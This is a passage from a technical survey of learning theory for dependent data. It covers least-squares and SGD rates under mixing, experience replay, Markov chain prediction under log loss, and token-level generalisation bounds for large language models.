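Suppose the data are stationary and β-mixing, and the class is weakly sub-Gaussian with d parameters. Let f* be the best predictor in the class and f̂ the least-squares fit. Ziemann and colleagues prove that after a burn-in, with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

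E[(f̂(X) − f*(X))²] ≤ cV(d + log(1/δ))/T.

V is the variance of a block sum of W_t g(X_t)/√E[g²], divided by the block length and maximized over functions g at a small distance from zero. If p is finite, a slightly higher moment replaces the variance. For richer classes, a measure of the class's complexity near f* replaces d.

The theorem requires the class to be convex unless the noise has mean zero given the current input. When neither condition holds, least squares can converge slowly even for independent data. Suppose the only predictors are the constants 1 and −1, and Y has mean 1/√T and variance 1. The better constant is 1, but least squares picks −1 about 16% of the time, and the excess risk is then 4/√T. The average excess risk is therefore about 0.63/√T.

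For linear models, the left side of the bound equals the excess risk, but for other convex classes it can be smaller. If the class contains the constants between 0 and 1 and Y has mean 2, the best predictor in the class is 1. Predicting 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.01 from the best predictor but an excess risk of 0.21.

*The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* had already established the result for linear models. Ziemann and colleagues assume only finite fourth moments (with a longer burn-in when the tails are heavy), and their leading constant can be brought close to 2. Their proof uses the Fuk–Nagaev inequality for sums in normed spaces, which doesn't extend to nonlinear classes. Both papers assume β-mixing instead of φ-mixing, so they can cover stationary linear systems with Gaussian noise.

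The burn-in in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* can be very long. For linear regression with bounded inputs and bounded martingale difference noise, the sufficient length grows with the square of the block length. Suppose there are ten independent inputs that are each 1 or −1, the noise is also 1 or −1, β(k) = exp(−k/50) and δ = 0.05. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, the sufficient length is about 500 million observations, though a shorter burn-in would probably be enough. For smoothness classes, the burn-in can grow exponentially with the number of variables unless the number of derivatives grows in proportion.

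### Why the upper and lower bounds agree

The lower bound contains the mixing time τ and the upper bound doesn't, but V can be of order τ. In the weather example, the best weight is 0 and the residual W_t is always 1, so W_tX_t equals X_t. The long-run variance of X_t is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε = 0.05.

The same calculation works for the construction with d parameters. When every state has the same probability of being left, the long-run variance in each direction, after scaling the inputs to variance 1, is

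(2d − 1)/(dε) − 1.

This is close to 2/ε for large d. The upper bound is therefore of order d/(εT), which matches the lower bound's order, τd/T.

Ziemann and colleagues explain the relationship more generally in their paper on linear regression. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, V is at most k times the variance of a single product of residual and scaled input, with equality if the data are constant within each block. In the lower bound, an adversary can choose a chain close to this extreme, whereas the upper bound uses the variance of the given process.

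In *Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation*, Mou, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) largely rule out the possibility that some other estimator could beat the long-run variance on a particular finite-state Markov chain. They study equations θ = Lθ + b, where a trajectory gives noisy observations of the matrix L and the vector b. Linear least squares is a special case because its solution satisfies a linear equation whose coefficients are averages over the data.

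The leading term of their error bound adds the variance of fresh observation noise at a single time to the long-run variance of the part of the error that the state determines. In the example with a curved relationship, the first is 1 and the second is 114c².

For the state-dependent part, Mou and colleagues prove a lower bound around any given chain. They consider nearby chains, whose transition probabilities differ from the original ones by a relative amount of order √(d/T) and whose solutions are close to the original solution. On at least one of these chains, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least a constant times the long-run variance term divided by T. The nearby chains are needed because an estimator could otherwise guess the right answer for the original chain. As in the weather example, the bound holds even if the estimator knows exactly how L and b depend on the state,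 as long as it doesn't know the transition probabilities. The result requires T to be at least of order τ²d², which is more than their upper bound needs.

### Estimating the long-run variance

To measure how much dependence increases the error, a practitioner should therefore estimate the long-run variance of the products of residuals and inputs. The mixing time doesn't determine this variance, as the cases a = 0.5 and a = −0.5 show. A simple method is to fit the model, multiply each residual by its input, sum these products within blocks, and divide the variance of the block sums by the block length. Newey–West standard errors, common in econometrics, rely on a similar estimate, a weighted sum of the products' covariances at different lags.

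Longer blocks make the variance estimate less biased but more variable. For the sample mean with a = 0.9 and 100,000 observations, the variance is 19 times what it would be for independent draws. With blocks of length 100, the estimate of this factor averages about 17.2, with a relative standard error of 4.5%. Blocks of length 1,000 bring the average to 18.8 but raise the relative standard error to 14%.

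If the model is strongly realizable, the block estimate should be close to the variance of the individual products. A clear difference means the past contains information the model doesn't use. The converse doesn't hold, since the shop's price experiment shows no difference even though past demand predicts future demand.

When a model ignores useful information, adding that information may reduce the error more than faster learning would. With a = 0.9, unit noise variance and 10,000 observations, the best constant prediction has an expected squared error of 5.26, and estimating the constant adds about 0.01. A model that uses the previous state has an expected squared error of 1, and estimating its coefficient adds about 0.0001. Almost all of the improvement comes from using the previous state.

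The long-run variance doesn't determine the burn-in, and a block estimate can be far too low if the trajectory has missed a rare state.

### Losses other than squared loss

For convex losses that may have no curvature, the best general rate depends on the mixing time τ. *Ergodic Mirror Descent* (Duchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2011) obtains an excess risk of order √(τ/T) when the loss can't change too quickly with the parameters, compared with 1/√T for independent data. It also gives a lower bound showing that no method can improve the √(τ/T) rate in general by more than a constant factor.

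The weather model again shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the loss is wX_t, with w between −1 and 1. The best w is −1 if wet days are more common and 1 if dry days are. Over 10,000 days, the sample mean of X_t has a standard error of about 0.044. If the true mean is also 0.044, a learner that uses the sign of the sample mean chooses the wrong w about 16% of the time. Its expected loss is then 0.087 higher than the best w's, so the average excess loss is 0.014. With independent days, the standard error is 0.01, and the same calculation with a true mean of 0.01 gives 0.003. The ratio of the two averages is √19, so the long-run variance determines how much the dependence increases the excess loss.

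For more general losses, *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) obtains the rate √(log n/n), where n is an effective sample size that is smaller than T but gets closer to it when the mixing coefficients decay faster. It allows the coefficients to decay like a sufficiently fast power of the lag, while much related work assumes geometric decay.

The method in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* also covers many other losses, but it needs a very small training error, which can be restrictive. For classification with the hinge loss and predictors with slope at most L, zero training error requires inputs with different labels to be at least 2/L apart. Ziemann and colleagues note that this more general approach doesn't seem to recover their sharp rates for squared loss.

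If a smooth loss has curvature at its minimum, standard large-sample theory gives a result much like the one for squared loss. The long-run variance of the loss gradient at the best parameters replaces the long-run variance of the residual times the input.

Mou and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds of this kind for some estimators that don't minimise a prediction loss, such as temporal-difference learning, which estimates the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. Its error at each step is the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state, minus the estimate at the current state. If the model contains the true values, this error has mean zero given the past, so only its variance at a single step enters the leading term of the bound. Otherwise, the covariances between errors at different steps enter as well.

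## Does stochastic gradient descent reach the same rate?

Engineers usually fit large models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which processes one observation at a time and adjusts the parameters slightly after each. For linear regression the update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηX_t(X_t·w_t − Y_t),

where η is the step size. The final estimate is usually an average of the later w_t. With independent data, this average has an excess risk of order σ²d/T even if η stays constant. On a trajectory, it can be much less accurate than least squares on the same observations.

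Passing through the data only once doesn't cause this loss. Linear least squares needs only the running sums of X_tX_tᵀ and X_tY_t, updated as each observation arrives. But this requires storing about d² numbers and doing about d² operations per observation, and most nonlinear models have no such shortcut.

### Noise that stays in the average

In the earlier example of household energy use with independent noise, the model has one parameter for wet days and one for dry days. On a wet day, SGD adjusts only the wet parameter. When the weather turns dry, the wet parameter keeps its latest value for 20 days on average, so the noise in that value is counted about 20 times in the averaged estimate. Least squares instead gives every wet day the same weight.

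If we average over all T days and ignore the starting error, SGD has an excess risk of about

(σ²/T) · [2 + 19η/(2 − η)].

Least squares has 2σ²/T. With η = 0.5, the risk of SGD is 8.3σ²/T. If the days were independent, the 19 would be 1.

Bresler and colleagues prove that the excess risk of constant-step SGD is at least of order ητσ²d/T on some chains, even if the noise is independent of the inputs. For a fixed η, this is τ times the best possible order.

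A smaller step reduces the penalty. At η = 0.01 the bracket is only 2.1, but the starting error in the wet parameter takes 69 wet days to halve, compared with one wet day at η = 0.5.

### A bias that averaging cannot remove

When the model is misspecified, constant-step SGD can converge to the wrong answer. In an example from Bresler and colleagues, a chain switches between two states with inputs 1/2 and −1, and the target is always 1/2. A weight of 1 fits the first state exactly, and a weight of −1/2 fits the second. The best single weight is −0.2, closer to −1/2 than to 1 because errors in the weight matter four times as much in the second state.

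SGD moves towards the weight that fits the current state. If the chain stays in each state for a very long time, the weight spends about half its time near 1 and half near −1/2, so its average is 0.25. With a switching probability of 0.05, the average is −0.081 for η = 0.1 and −0.184 for η = 0.01, and more data don't bring either closer to −0.2.

Because the bias is nearly proportional to η, Richardson–Romberg extrapolation can cancel most of it. The method runs SGD twice on the same data, with step sizes η and 2η, and subtracts the second estimate from twice the first. In the example, step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 give −0.1844 and −0.1698, which combine to give −0.1989. Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, show that extrapolation reduces the bias from order η to order η². *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear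 Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) describes how the bias depends on both the mixing time and the step size. For linear problems, Levin, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *High-Order Error Bounds for Markovian LSA with Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, prove that the leading error after extrapolation matches the large-sample optimum, which depends on the long-run variance.

Another solution is to choose a smaller step size for a longer trajectory. Mou and colleagues use a step of order T^(−2/3). The squared bias is then of order T^(−4/3), which is smaller than 1/T, while the T steps together are still large enough to erase the starting error. Dependence affects their bound only through the long-run variance in the leading term and a further term of order (τd/T)^(4/3), up to logarithms. The factor τ in the lower bound for SGD therefore comes from keeping the step size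 fixed.

### Dropping observations and running copies

Bresler and colleagues also study two ways to keep a constant step. The first, data dropping, runs SGD on one observation in every K, with K of order τ log T. The observations it keeps are almost independent, so the usual guarantees for SGD apply to them. For the weather model with a million days, making the error from the remaining dependence as small as 1/T² would, under their theorem, mean keeping one day in 700, or 1,428 observations.

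The second method, parallel SGD, uses the other observations too. It runs K copies of SGD and averages their estimates. The first copy gets observations 1, K + 1, 2K + 1 and so on, and the second gets observations 2, K + 2, 2K + 2 and so on. Neighbouring copies get almost the same inputs, but if the noise is independent of the inputs, their errors from noise are uncorrelated. Averaging K copies therefore divides the variance from noise by K, which makes up for each copy having only T/K observations.

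The table compares their results, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Method | Error from noise | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified | SGD with a constant step | Can keep a constant bias | τσ²d/T |
| Misspecified | SGD on about one point in τ | τσ²d/T | τσ²d/T |
| Independent noise | SGD with a constant step | τσ²d/T | σ²d/T |
| Independent noise | Parallel SGD | σ²d/T | σ²d/T |
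| Independent noise, Gaussian autoregressive inputs | Experience replay | √τσ²d/T | σ²d/T |

Data dropping is minimax optimal in the misspecified case, but it can waste most of the data when the process is easier. Parallel SGD recovers the full rate, but both methods need a trajectory of length of order κτ to remove the initial error, where κ is the condition number.

### Experience replay

Experience replay is a common technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and observing rewards. Bresler and colleagues analyse this version:

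1. Store a stretch of the trajectory in a buffer.
2. Discard the first u observations, so that successive buffers are almost independent.
3. Make B updates, each using an observation drawn at random from the B that remain.
4. Move to the next buffer, and finally average the estimates from the ends of the later buffers.

They apply it to inputs that follow X_{t+1} = √(1 − ε²)X_t + εG_{t+1}, where the G_t are independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in each coordinate. Each target is a linear function of its input plus independent noise. The mixing time of the inputs is of order log(d)/ε².

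When ε is small, consecutive inputs are almost parallel. Once SGD has adjusted to one input, the next adds little, so the starting error shrinks by a fraction of at most about ε²/d per step. Inputs drawn at random from a buffer are usually further apart in time. The number of directions in which B updates on such inputs can halve the error is proportional to εB, so the error shrinks by a fraction of order ε/d per step. Sampling from the buffer therefore speeds up the decay by a factor of order 1/ε, which is about √τ.

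The theorem requires ε ≤ 0.21, a buffer size B of at least ε^(−7) observations and a dimension of order B⁴. Even at ε = 0.21, this means about 55,000 observations per buffer and, ignoring constants, 10¹⁹ dimensions. The simulations are therefore better evidence for problems of practical size. Bresler and colleagues used 10 dimensions, ε = 0.01, buffers of 10,000 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.001, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Replay's error began to fall after about d√τ observations, compared with dτ for both ordinary SGD and data dropping. By about 50,000 observations, the error remaining from replay's starting point was smaller than its error from noise.

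After ten million observations, replay's squared error in the weights was about 2 × 10⁻⁹, as the theory predicted. Least squares would have an error of about σ²d²/T, or 10⁻¹¹, on the same data. Replay is faster than ordinary SGD here but still far from the full rate.

### Processing the data backwards

In an autoregressive system, the noise is part of the next input, which creates a bias even when the model is correct. Suppose SGD starts at the true coefficient of X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t, where the W_t are independent. After two steps in the usual order, its error is

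ηX_1W_1 + ηX_0W_0(1 − ηX_1²).

The second term doesn't have mean zero, because X_1 contains W_0. Its mean is −2aη²vσ², where v is the variance of the state, so SGD pulls the estimate towards zero. If SGD processes the later observation first, the error is instead

ηX_0W_0 + ηX_1W_1(1 − ηX_0²).

Both terms now have mean zero, because W_1 is independent of X_0 and X_1.

The bias in the usual order approaches about −2aηv. With a = 0.9, unit noise variance and η = 0.0001, it adds about 0.0000047 to the excess risk, nearly five times the benchmark of 0.000001 for a million observations. This step size equals T^(−2/3) for a million observations, so the bias can dominate even when the step shrinks at the rate that Mou and colleagues use. With a billion observations, the same rate gives η = 0.000001, and the bias adds only about half the benchmark.

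Jain, Nagaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Streaming Linear System Identification with Reverse Experience Replay*, turn the reversal into a streaming method. They fill a buffer, process its observations from latest to earliest, and discard the observations in a gap before the next buffer. The gap is of order τ log T and a tenth as long as the buffer, so they discard about 9% of the data. They average the estimates from the end of each buffer.

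For a stable linear system with noise variance σ² in each of d directions, the method's excess risk is of order σ²d²/T, plus terms that shrink faster. Up to a constant, this is the independent-data rate for the d² entries of A, and Jain and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. However, the user needs an upper bound on the norm of A to set the gap and the step size.

In an experiment on a five-dimensional system with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, using ten million observations and buffers of 100 with gaps of 10, reverse replay was about as accurate as least squares. The errors of ordinary SGD and random-order replay levelled off well above that of least squares. Random order doesn't remove the bias because it still often puts an earlier observation before a later one. *Distributed Online System Identification for LTI Systems Using Reverse Experience Replay* (Chang and Shahrampour, 2022)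 extends the method to a network of identical systems, where the error falls as the network grows.

### Nonlinear systems

In *Near-optimal Offline and Streaming Algorithms for Learning Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, Jain, Nagaraj and colleagues (2021) apply reverse replay to generalised linear systems, X_{t+1} = ψ(AX_t) + W_t. As before, ζ is the smallest slope of ψ. Squared error is generally not convex in A for these systems, so they instead use a convex loss with gradient (ψ(AX_t) − X_{t+1})X_tᵀ.

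Reversal no longer removes the bias exactly, because each update multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the slope of ψ near the current estimate, and that estimate already depends on later noise. Jain and colleagues show that changing one noise value barely changes the estimate if the step is small, a form of algorithmic stability. They use a step of order T^(−13/14).

For stable systems with a twice-differentiable ψ, the squared error in A is then of order

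σ²d² log T/(ζ²Tλ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the states' second-moment matrix. Earlier bounds were of order d²τ/T. Reverse replay therefore recovers the full rate up to a logarithm, though its buffer needs memory of order d²τ². If the program can store all the data, a quasi-Newton method achieves a similar rate even when the system doesn't mix within T steps.

In a simulation with 100,000 observations and a spectral radius of 0.98, one pass of reverse replay nearly matched the methods that store all the data. Ordinary SGD and random-order replay did worse. Reverse replay worked there even though the simulation used a leaky ReLU, which has a kink and so lacks the smoothness that the theorem requires. However, Jain and colleagues prove that when ψ(x) = max(x, 0), every algorithm needs a number of observations exponential in d to recover A in the worst case.

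### Deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action in each state. The program stores past transitions in a replay buffer, draws batches from it, and fits the network to the observed reward plus an earlier network's estimate of the best future reward. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses this training as a sequence of regressions on dependent data.

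The analysis assumes that the batches are tau-mixing, a condition unrelated to the mixing time τ. The tau-mixing coefficient measures how much the past changes the expected value of any function with slope at most 1, averaged over possible pasts. For target functions with s derivatives and d effective dimensions, the unsquared error from n observations is at most of order n^(−s/(2s+2d)), up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for independent data is n^(−s/(2s+d)). With s = d = 2, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 8 times for independent data.

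This is worse than dividing the sample size by a constant, because the exponent changes. Halgryn and colleagues attribute the loss to a smaller effective sample size, but in their proof that size is n/log n, which would slow the rate only by a logarithmic factor. The exponent changes because their bound on the squared error contains the square of the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class, where the bound for independent data has only the logarithm. Independent observations are also tau-mixing, so the theorem gives them the same slower rate. It therefore doesn't establish that dependence slows deep Q-learning by this amount.

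The way the program draws a batch also matters. If it keeps the observations in their original order and never repeats one, two observations ℓ places apart in the batch are at least ℓ steps apart in the trajectory, so the trajectory's bound on dependence also applies to the batch. Standard deep Q-learning draws with replacement, so a batch can contain the same observation more than once.

Halgryn and colleagues estimated dependence in three standard test environments and found that replay reduced but did not eliminate it. In CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, dependence decayed slowly along the trajectory but roughly exponentially within batches made from contiguous blocks. Their theory assumes a stationary trajectory from a fixed policy, but in practice the policy changes as the network learns.

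## Does the 1/T rate hold for predicting the next symbol?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It is trained to minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and a model that assigns probability 1/2 to the correct token has a loss of 0.69 nats.

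For log loss on a finite-state process, the average excess loss along one trajectory falls as 1/T up to a logarithmic factor, however slowly the process mixes. The proof is shorter than the one for least squares, but it covers a narrower kind of error.

### The chain rule

Suppose someone draws an unknown parameter θ from a known prior and then generates x_1, …, x_T from the model P_θ. Before each step, a learner announces a distribution Q for the next symbol. Its excess log loss at step t, compared with a forecaster who knows θ, is

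log [P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) / Q(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})].

The conditional probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their logarithms add up. The total excess loss is therefore

log [P_θ(x_1, …, x_T) / Q(x_1, …, x_T)].

The learner minimises the expected total by averaging the models P_θ, weighted by their probability given the data so far. The minimum equals the mutual information between θ and the sequence, the amount of information the data contain about θ. The argument does not require the observations to be independent or the process to mix.

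For a fixed finite-state model with p free parameters, this information is about (p/2) log T. T observations determine each parameter to within roughly 1/√T, so they distinguish about √T values of it. That gives log √T = ½ log T nats per parameter. A slowly mixing sequence may determine the parameters less precisely, but then it also carries less information about them, so the total excess loss is smaller.

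The average excess loss is therefore about p log T/(2T). With independent data, the excess loss at step t is about p/(2t), and these terms also sum to (p/2) log T. The logarithm in the average comes from the early steps, when the learner has little data.

Outside finite-state models, the information can grow faster than this. In the explosive system with a = 1.1, the error in the coefficient shrinks like 1.1^(−T), so the information grows by log 1.1, or about 0.095 nats, at every step. The average excess loss therefore never falls below 0.095 nats, which matches the earlier finding that the next-step squared error of least squares stays at 0.21σ².

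### A chain with ten states

A Markov chain with 10 states has p = 90 free parameters, because each row of its transition matrix contains 10 probabilities that sum to one. For T = 100,000, (p/2) log T is 518 nats, or 0.0052 per step. With independent data, the benchmark for the last step is p/(2T), or 0.00045.

Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, give an explicit bound for a simple predictor, the add-one rule. If the trajectory has visited state i N_i times and moved from there to state j N_ij times, the rule predicts j with probability (N_ij + 1)/(N_i + k), where k is the number of states. Its total log loss exceeds that of any Markov chain by at most

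k(k − 1) · [log(1 + (T − 1)/(k(k − 1))) + 1] + log k.

For the ten-state chain, the bound is 724 nats, or 0.0072 per step. It holds for every sequence, even one that no Markov chain produced, so misspecification doesn't weaken it. In that case, the comparison is with the Markov chain that best fits that sequence.

In the proof, the extra loss from learning a state's row of transition probabilities depends on how often the chain visits that state, but not on when. The worst case is a chain that visits all states equally often. A chain that never leaves its first state mixes as badly as possible, but the add-one rule loses only 93 nats on it in total because the rule has just one row to learn.

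### What a small average leaves open

As in regression, a predictor that does well on its training trajectory can do badly on a fresh one. Suppose the ten states form two cycles of five. The chain moves around its current cycle and jumps to the other with probability one in a million per step. A trajectory of 100,000 steps stays in one cycle with probability 0.90. The learner then has no data on the other five states, so the add-one rule gives each possible next state probability 1/10, and the excess loss there is 2.3 nats per step. A fresh stationary trajectory spends half its time in the unseen cycle on average, so the expected excess loss is about 1.04 nats per step if the learner stops updating. That is over 140 times the bound for the training trajectory.

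A bound on the sum also allows the loss at any single step, including the last, to be large. The argument applies to the Bayesian average or the add-one rule, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network trained by gradient descent. One can measure such a network's loss on each new observation before it updates, but the chain rule doesn't limit the total.

### The next state after the trajectory ends

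Han, Jana and Wu also bound the expected excess log loss for the first state after the observed trajectory, which addresses the forecaster's question about how the same trajectory continues. For a stationary chain, this bound follows from the bound on the sum. Their predictor applies the add-one rule to the most recent t observations, for every t up to T, and averages the predictions. By stationarity, a prediction from the last t observations has the same expected excess loss as one from the first t. Since log loss is convex, the averaged prediction's expected excess loss is at most the average of these losses. For the ten-state chain, the expected excess loss at the next step is therefore also at most about 0.0072.

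The best possible worst-case risk for k ≥ 3 states is of order

(k²/T) · log(T/k²),

as long as k is at most a small multiple of √T. The lower bound shows that no predictor can remove the logarithm without a further assumption. It remains open whether the ordinary add-one rule, applied once to the whole trajectory, reaches the same order.

The logarithm already appears with three states. Suppose the chain leaves state 1 with probability 2/T per step and switches between states 2 and 3 with an unknown probability q. For large T, about 16% of trajectories start in state 1, leave once and don't return. In these trajectories, the number of steps s spent in states 2 and 3 is roughly uniform between 1 and T, and only those steps provide information about q. The excess loss is of order 1/s, and the average of 1/s is about (log T)/T. For T = 100,000, this average is 12 times 1/T.

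With two states the penalty is smaller, of order (log log T)/T. The difficult trajectories are those that switch once, from state 2 to state 1, and then stay in state 1 for the last s steps. The learner has never seen the chain leave state 1, but after s steps without a departure it can infer that departures are probably rare. Predicting a departure with probability 1/s still gives a loss of about 1/s if the true probability is zero, and averaging that over s again gives (log T)/T. A smaller guess of 1/(s log T) reduces this average to order 1/T, but increases the loss by a factor of about log log T when the true probability is near 1/s. This fails in the three-state example because q can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner can't guess its value in advance from a long stay in states 2 and 3.

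*On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) gave an upper bound of order k²(log log T)/T for chains with k states. According to Han and colleagues, its proof relies on implicit mixing assumptions, and their lower bound rules out that rate for general chains with three or more states.

Mixing removes the logarithm. For reversible chains with any fixed number of states k, the risk is of order 1/T exactly when the spectral gap stays above a positive constant. For larger k, the add-one rule achieves k²/T if the gap is at least of order ((log k)/k)^(1/4). Ignoring the constant, this threshold is 0.69 for 10 states and 0.12 for 50,000. A gap of order (log T)²/k is enough when k is at least of order (log T)⁶, but if the constants are 1 and T exceeds k², meeting that condition on k takes about 10²⁰ observations.

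Slow mixing therefore increases the prediction error by at most a logarithmic factor, whereas the worst-case lower bound for misspecified regression contains the full factor τ. One reason is that the trajectory has usually visited the final state often, while estimating the whole transition matrix would also require accuracy in rare states. The upper bound relies on both stationarity and log loss, and Han and colleagues leave the question open for other losses.

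### Longer memory

Text depends on much more than the previous token. If the next symbol depends on the previous m symbols, the optimal risk is of order (k^(m+1)/T) · log(T/k^(m+1)) for fixed m. With a vocabulary of k = 32,000 tokens and m = 2, k^(m+1) is about 33 trillion, more than the number of tokens in most training sets.

Hidden Markov models allow unlimited memory with far fewer parameters. An unobserved Markov chain generates each symbol from its current state, so even very old symbols can help predict the next one. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, bound the risk by the total excess loss divided by T, plus a term for the information about the next symbol that a shorter window misses. With k hidden states, this memory term is at most (log k)/T. For k hidden states and ℓ symbols, the optimal risk is of order

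(kℓ/T) · log(T/(kℓ)) + (k²/T) · log(T/k²)

for long enough trajectories, again without a mixing condition. Their optimal algorithm takes time T^O(k² + kℓ), which is impractical except for tiny models. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to this rate when there are many hidden states or symbols.

The rate also depends on the model having finitely many parameters. In a renewal process, the waiting times between events, such as the days between a driver's accidents, are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The optimal risk for these processes is of order 1/√T.

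### Counting tokens instead of documents

These results don't bound the error of an actual language model. Earlier bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. That left so few examples that the bounds were informative only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses individual tokens as the data points instead.

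Let h be a model chosen before seeing the text. At each position, h has an expected log loss under the true distribution of the next token given the preceding context. The expected loss minus the actual loss has mean zero given the past, even if h is a poor model and the tokens are strongly dependent. These differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality, the martingale version of Hoeffding's, bounds their average.

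To cover a model chosen after seeing the data, Lotfi and colleagues fix a code for models in advance and give models with shorter codes a larger share of the allowed failure probability. If h has a code of L nats, the loss ranges over an interval of length Δ and there are m tokens, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ · √((L + log(1/δ))/(2m)).

To keep Δ finite, they mix the model's predictions with a small uniform probability.

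The left side measures the loss when every training context stays fixed and only the next token is redrawn, so it differs from the expected loss on new documents, whose contexts would also be new. If each context determined its next token, redrawing would change nothing and the left side would equal the training loss. The bound resembles the noise half of the least-squares argument, but has no counterpart to the lower bound that transfers accuracy from training inputs to fresh ones. It would hold for the chain with two cycles even if the trajectory had missed one of them.

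Lotfi and colleagues respond that the next token is often far from certain, especially at the start of a sentence. They also estimated the left side for GPT-2 models of different sizes by redrawing tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But the published comparison has only four model sizes, so almost any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly.

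The following bounds hold at 95% confidence for compressed versions of pretrained models. The GPT-2 bounds use 9 billion tokens of web text, and the LLaMA2 bounds use a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. One bit is 0.69 nats.

| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
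| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

All of these beat a uniform guess. Within each family, larger models have lower training loss but worse bounds, because their code length is greater. At two bits per parameter, the square root in the bound is about 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and it is multiplied by the loss range, which is roughly 15 or more.

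The same method shows how quickly tables of transition counts become too large. For Markov chains that use the previous 1, 2 and 4 tokens, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds of 10.5, 15.3 and 22.4 bits. For versions of GPT-2 restricted to the same contexts, the bounds were 11.1, 9.0 and 7.9 bits.

### A faster leading term

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same token-level loss with an inequality of the type introduced by David Freedman, which also uses the loss's variation. Let C be the code length per token (plus a negligible confidence term) and V the number of possible tokens. The expected loss of a smoothed and quantised version of the model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

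C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Σ measures how much the loss varies around its expected value under the model's own predictions, √(2C) is the penalty for smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from storing the parameters with fewer bits.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens. C is then about 1/9, and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of around 2 and a loss of 10.8 for guessing uniformly. With the same C and a loss range of 11 nats, Azuma's inequality would give 2.6 for the first term alone.

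For a model of fixed size, C falls as 1/T, so the largest term has the fast rate. But the terms with √C fall only as 1/√T and eventually dominate. Finzi and colleagues think a better treatment of unbounded losses might remove the smoothing term. The variation term is harder to avoid because real text is unpredictable. In their measurements on the Pythia models, Σ levelled off near 0.27 as the models grew.

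They evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 70 million parameters or more, quantised to four bits per parameter. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it didn't quantise properly. The bound improved with model size only through the variation and quantisation terms. Since they kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, C didn't change.

C can also be estimated using the chain-rule sum. Finzi and colleagues add up how much the loss on each token, measured before the model trains on it, exceeds the final model's loss. This total, the area between the training curve and its final level, estimates how much information the model has absorbed. On the Pythia models it grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count, so the information per token falls with scale. The resulting bounds are looser at these sizes but are predicted to become the tighter ones at 20 to 30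 billion parameters. They are also less rigorous, because the calculation uses the final model's log loss in place of the shortest possible description of the data given the model.

Even this more favourable estimate doesn't give a 1/T rate. If training loss follows the power law that Finzi and colleagues use, the information per token falls as T^(−0.37), and the smoothing term as T^(−0.185). The model grows with its training set, so the p in p log T/T isn't fixed.

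### Why mixing returns for fresh trajectories

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* studies the loss on entirely fresh trajectories, with new contexts as well as new next tokens. The training data are N independent trajectories of length T. If I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned model, the expected generalisation gap is at most

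(2B(1 + 2ρ) + log V) · √(τI/(2NT)).

Here ρ is the number of previous tokens the model uses, B bounds the scores it converts into probabilities, and τ is a version of the mixing time. The model class doesn't need to contain the true process.

The mixing time matters here because the loss now varies in two ways. A token's loss differs from its expected value given the context, and that expected value differs from the average over all contexts. The first difference is a martingale difference, as in the token-level bounds, but the second depends on which contexts the trajectory visited. Suppose a text switches between prose, where a model's expected loss is 3 nats per token, and computer code, where it is 1. If it switches with probability 1/1,000 per token, the share of code in 100,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which moves the average loss by 0.1 nats. Variation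 of 2 nats in individual losses around their conditional expectations would move the average by only 0.006 nats.

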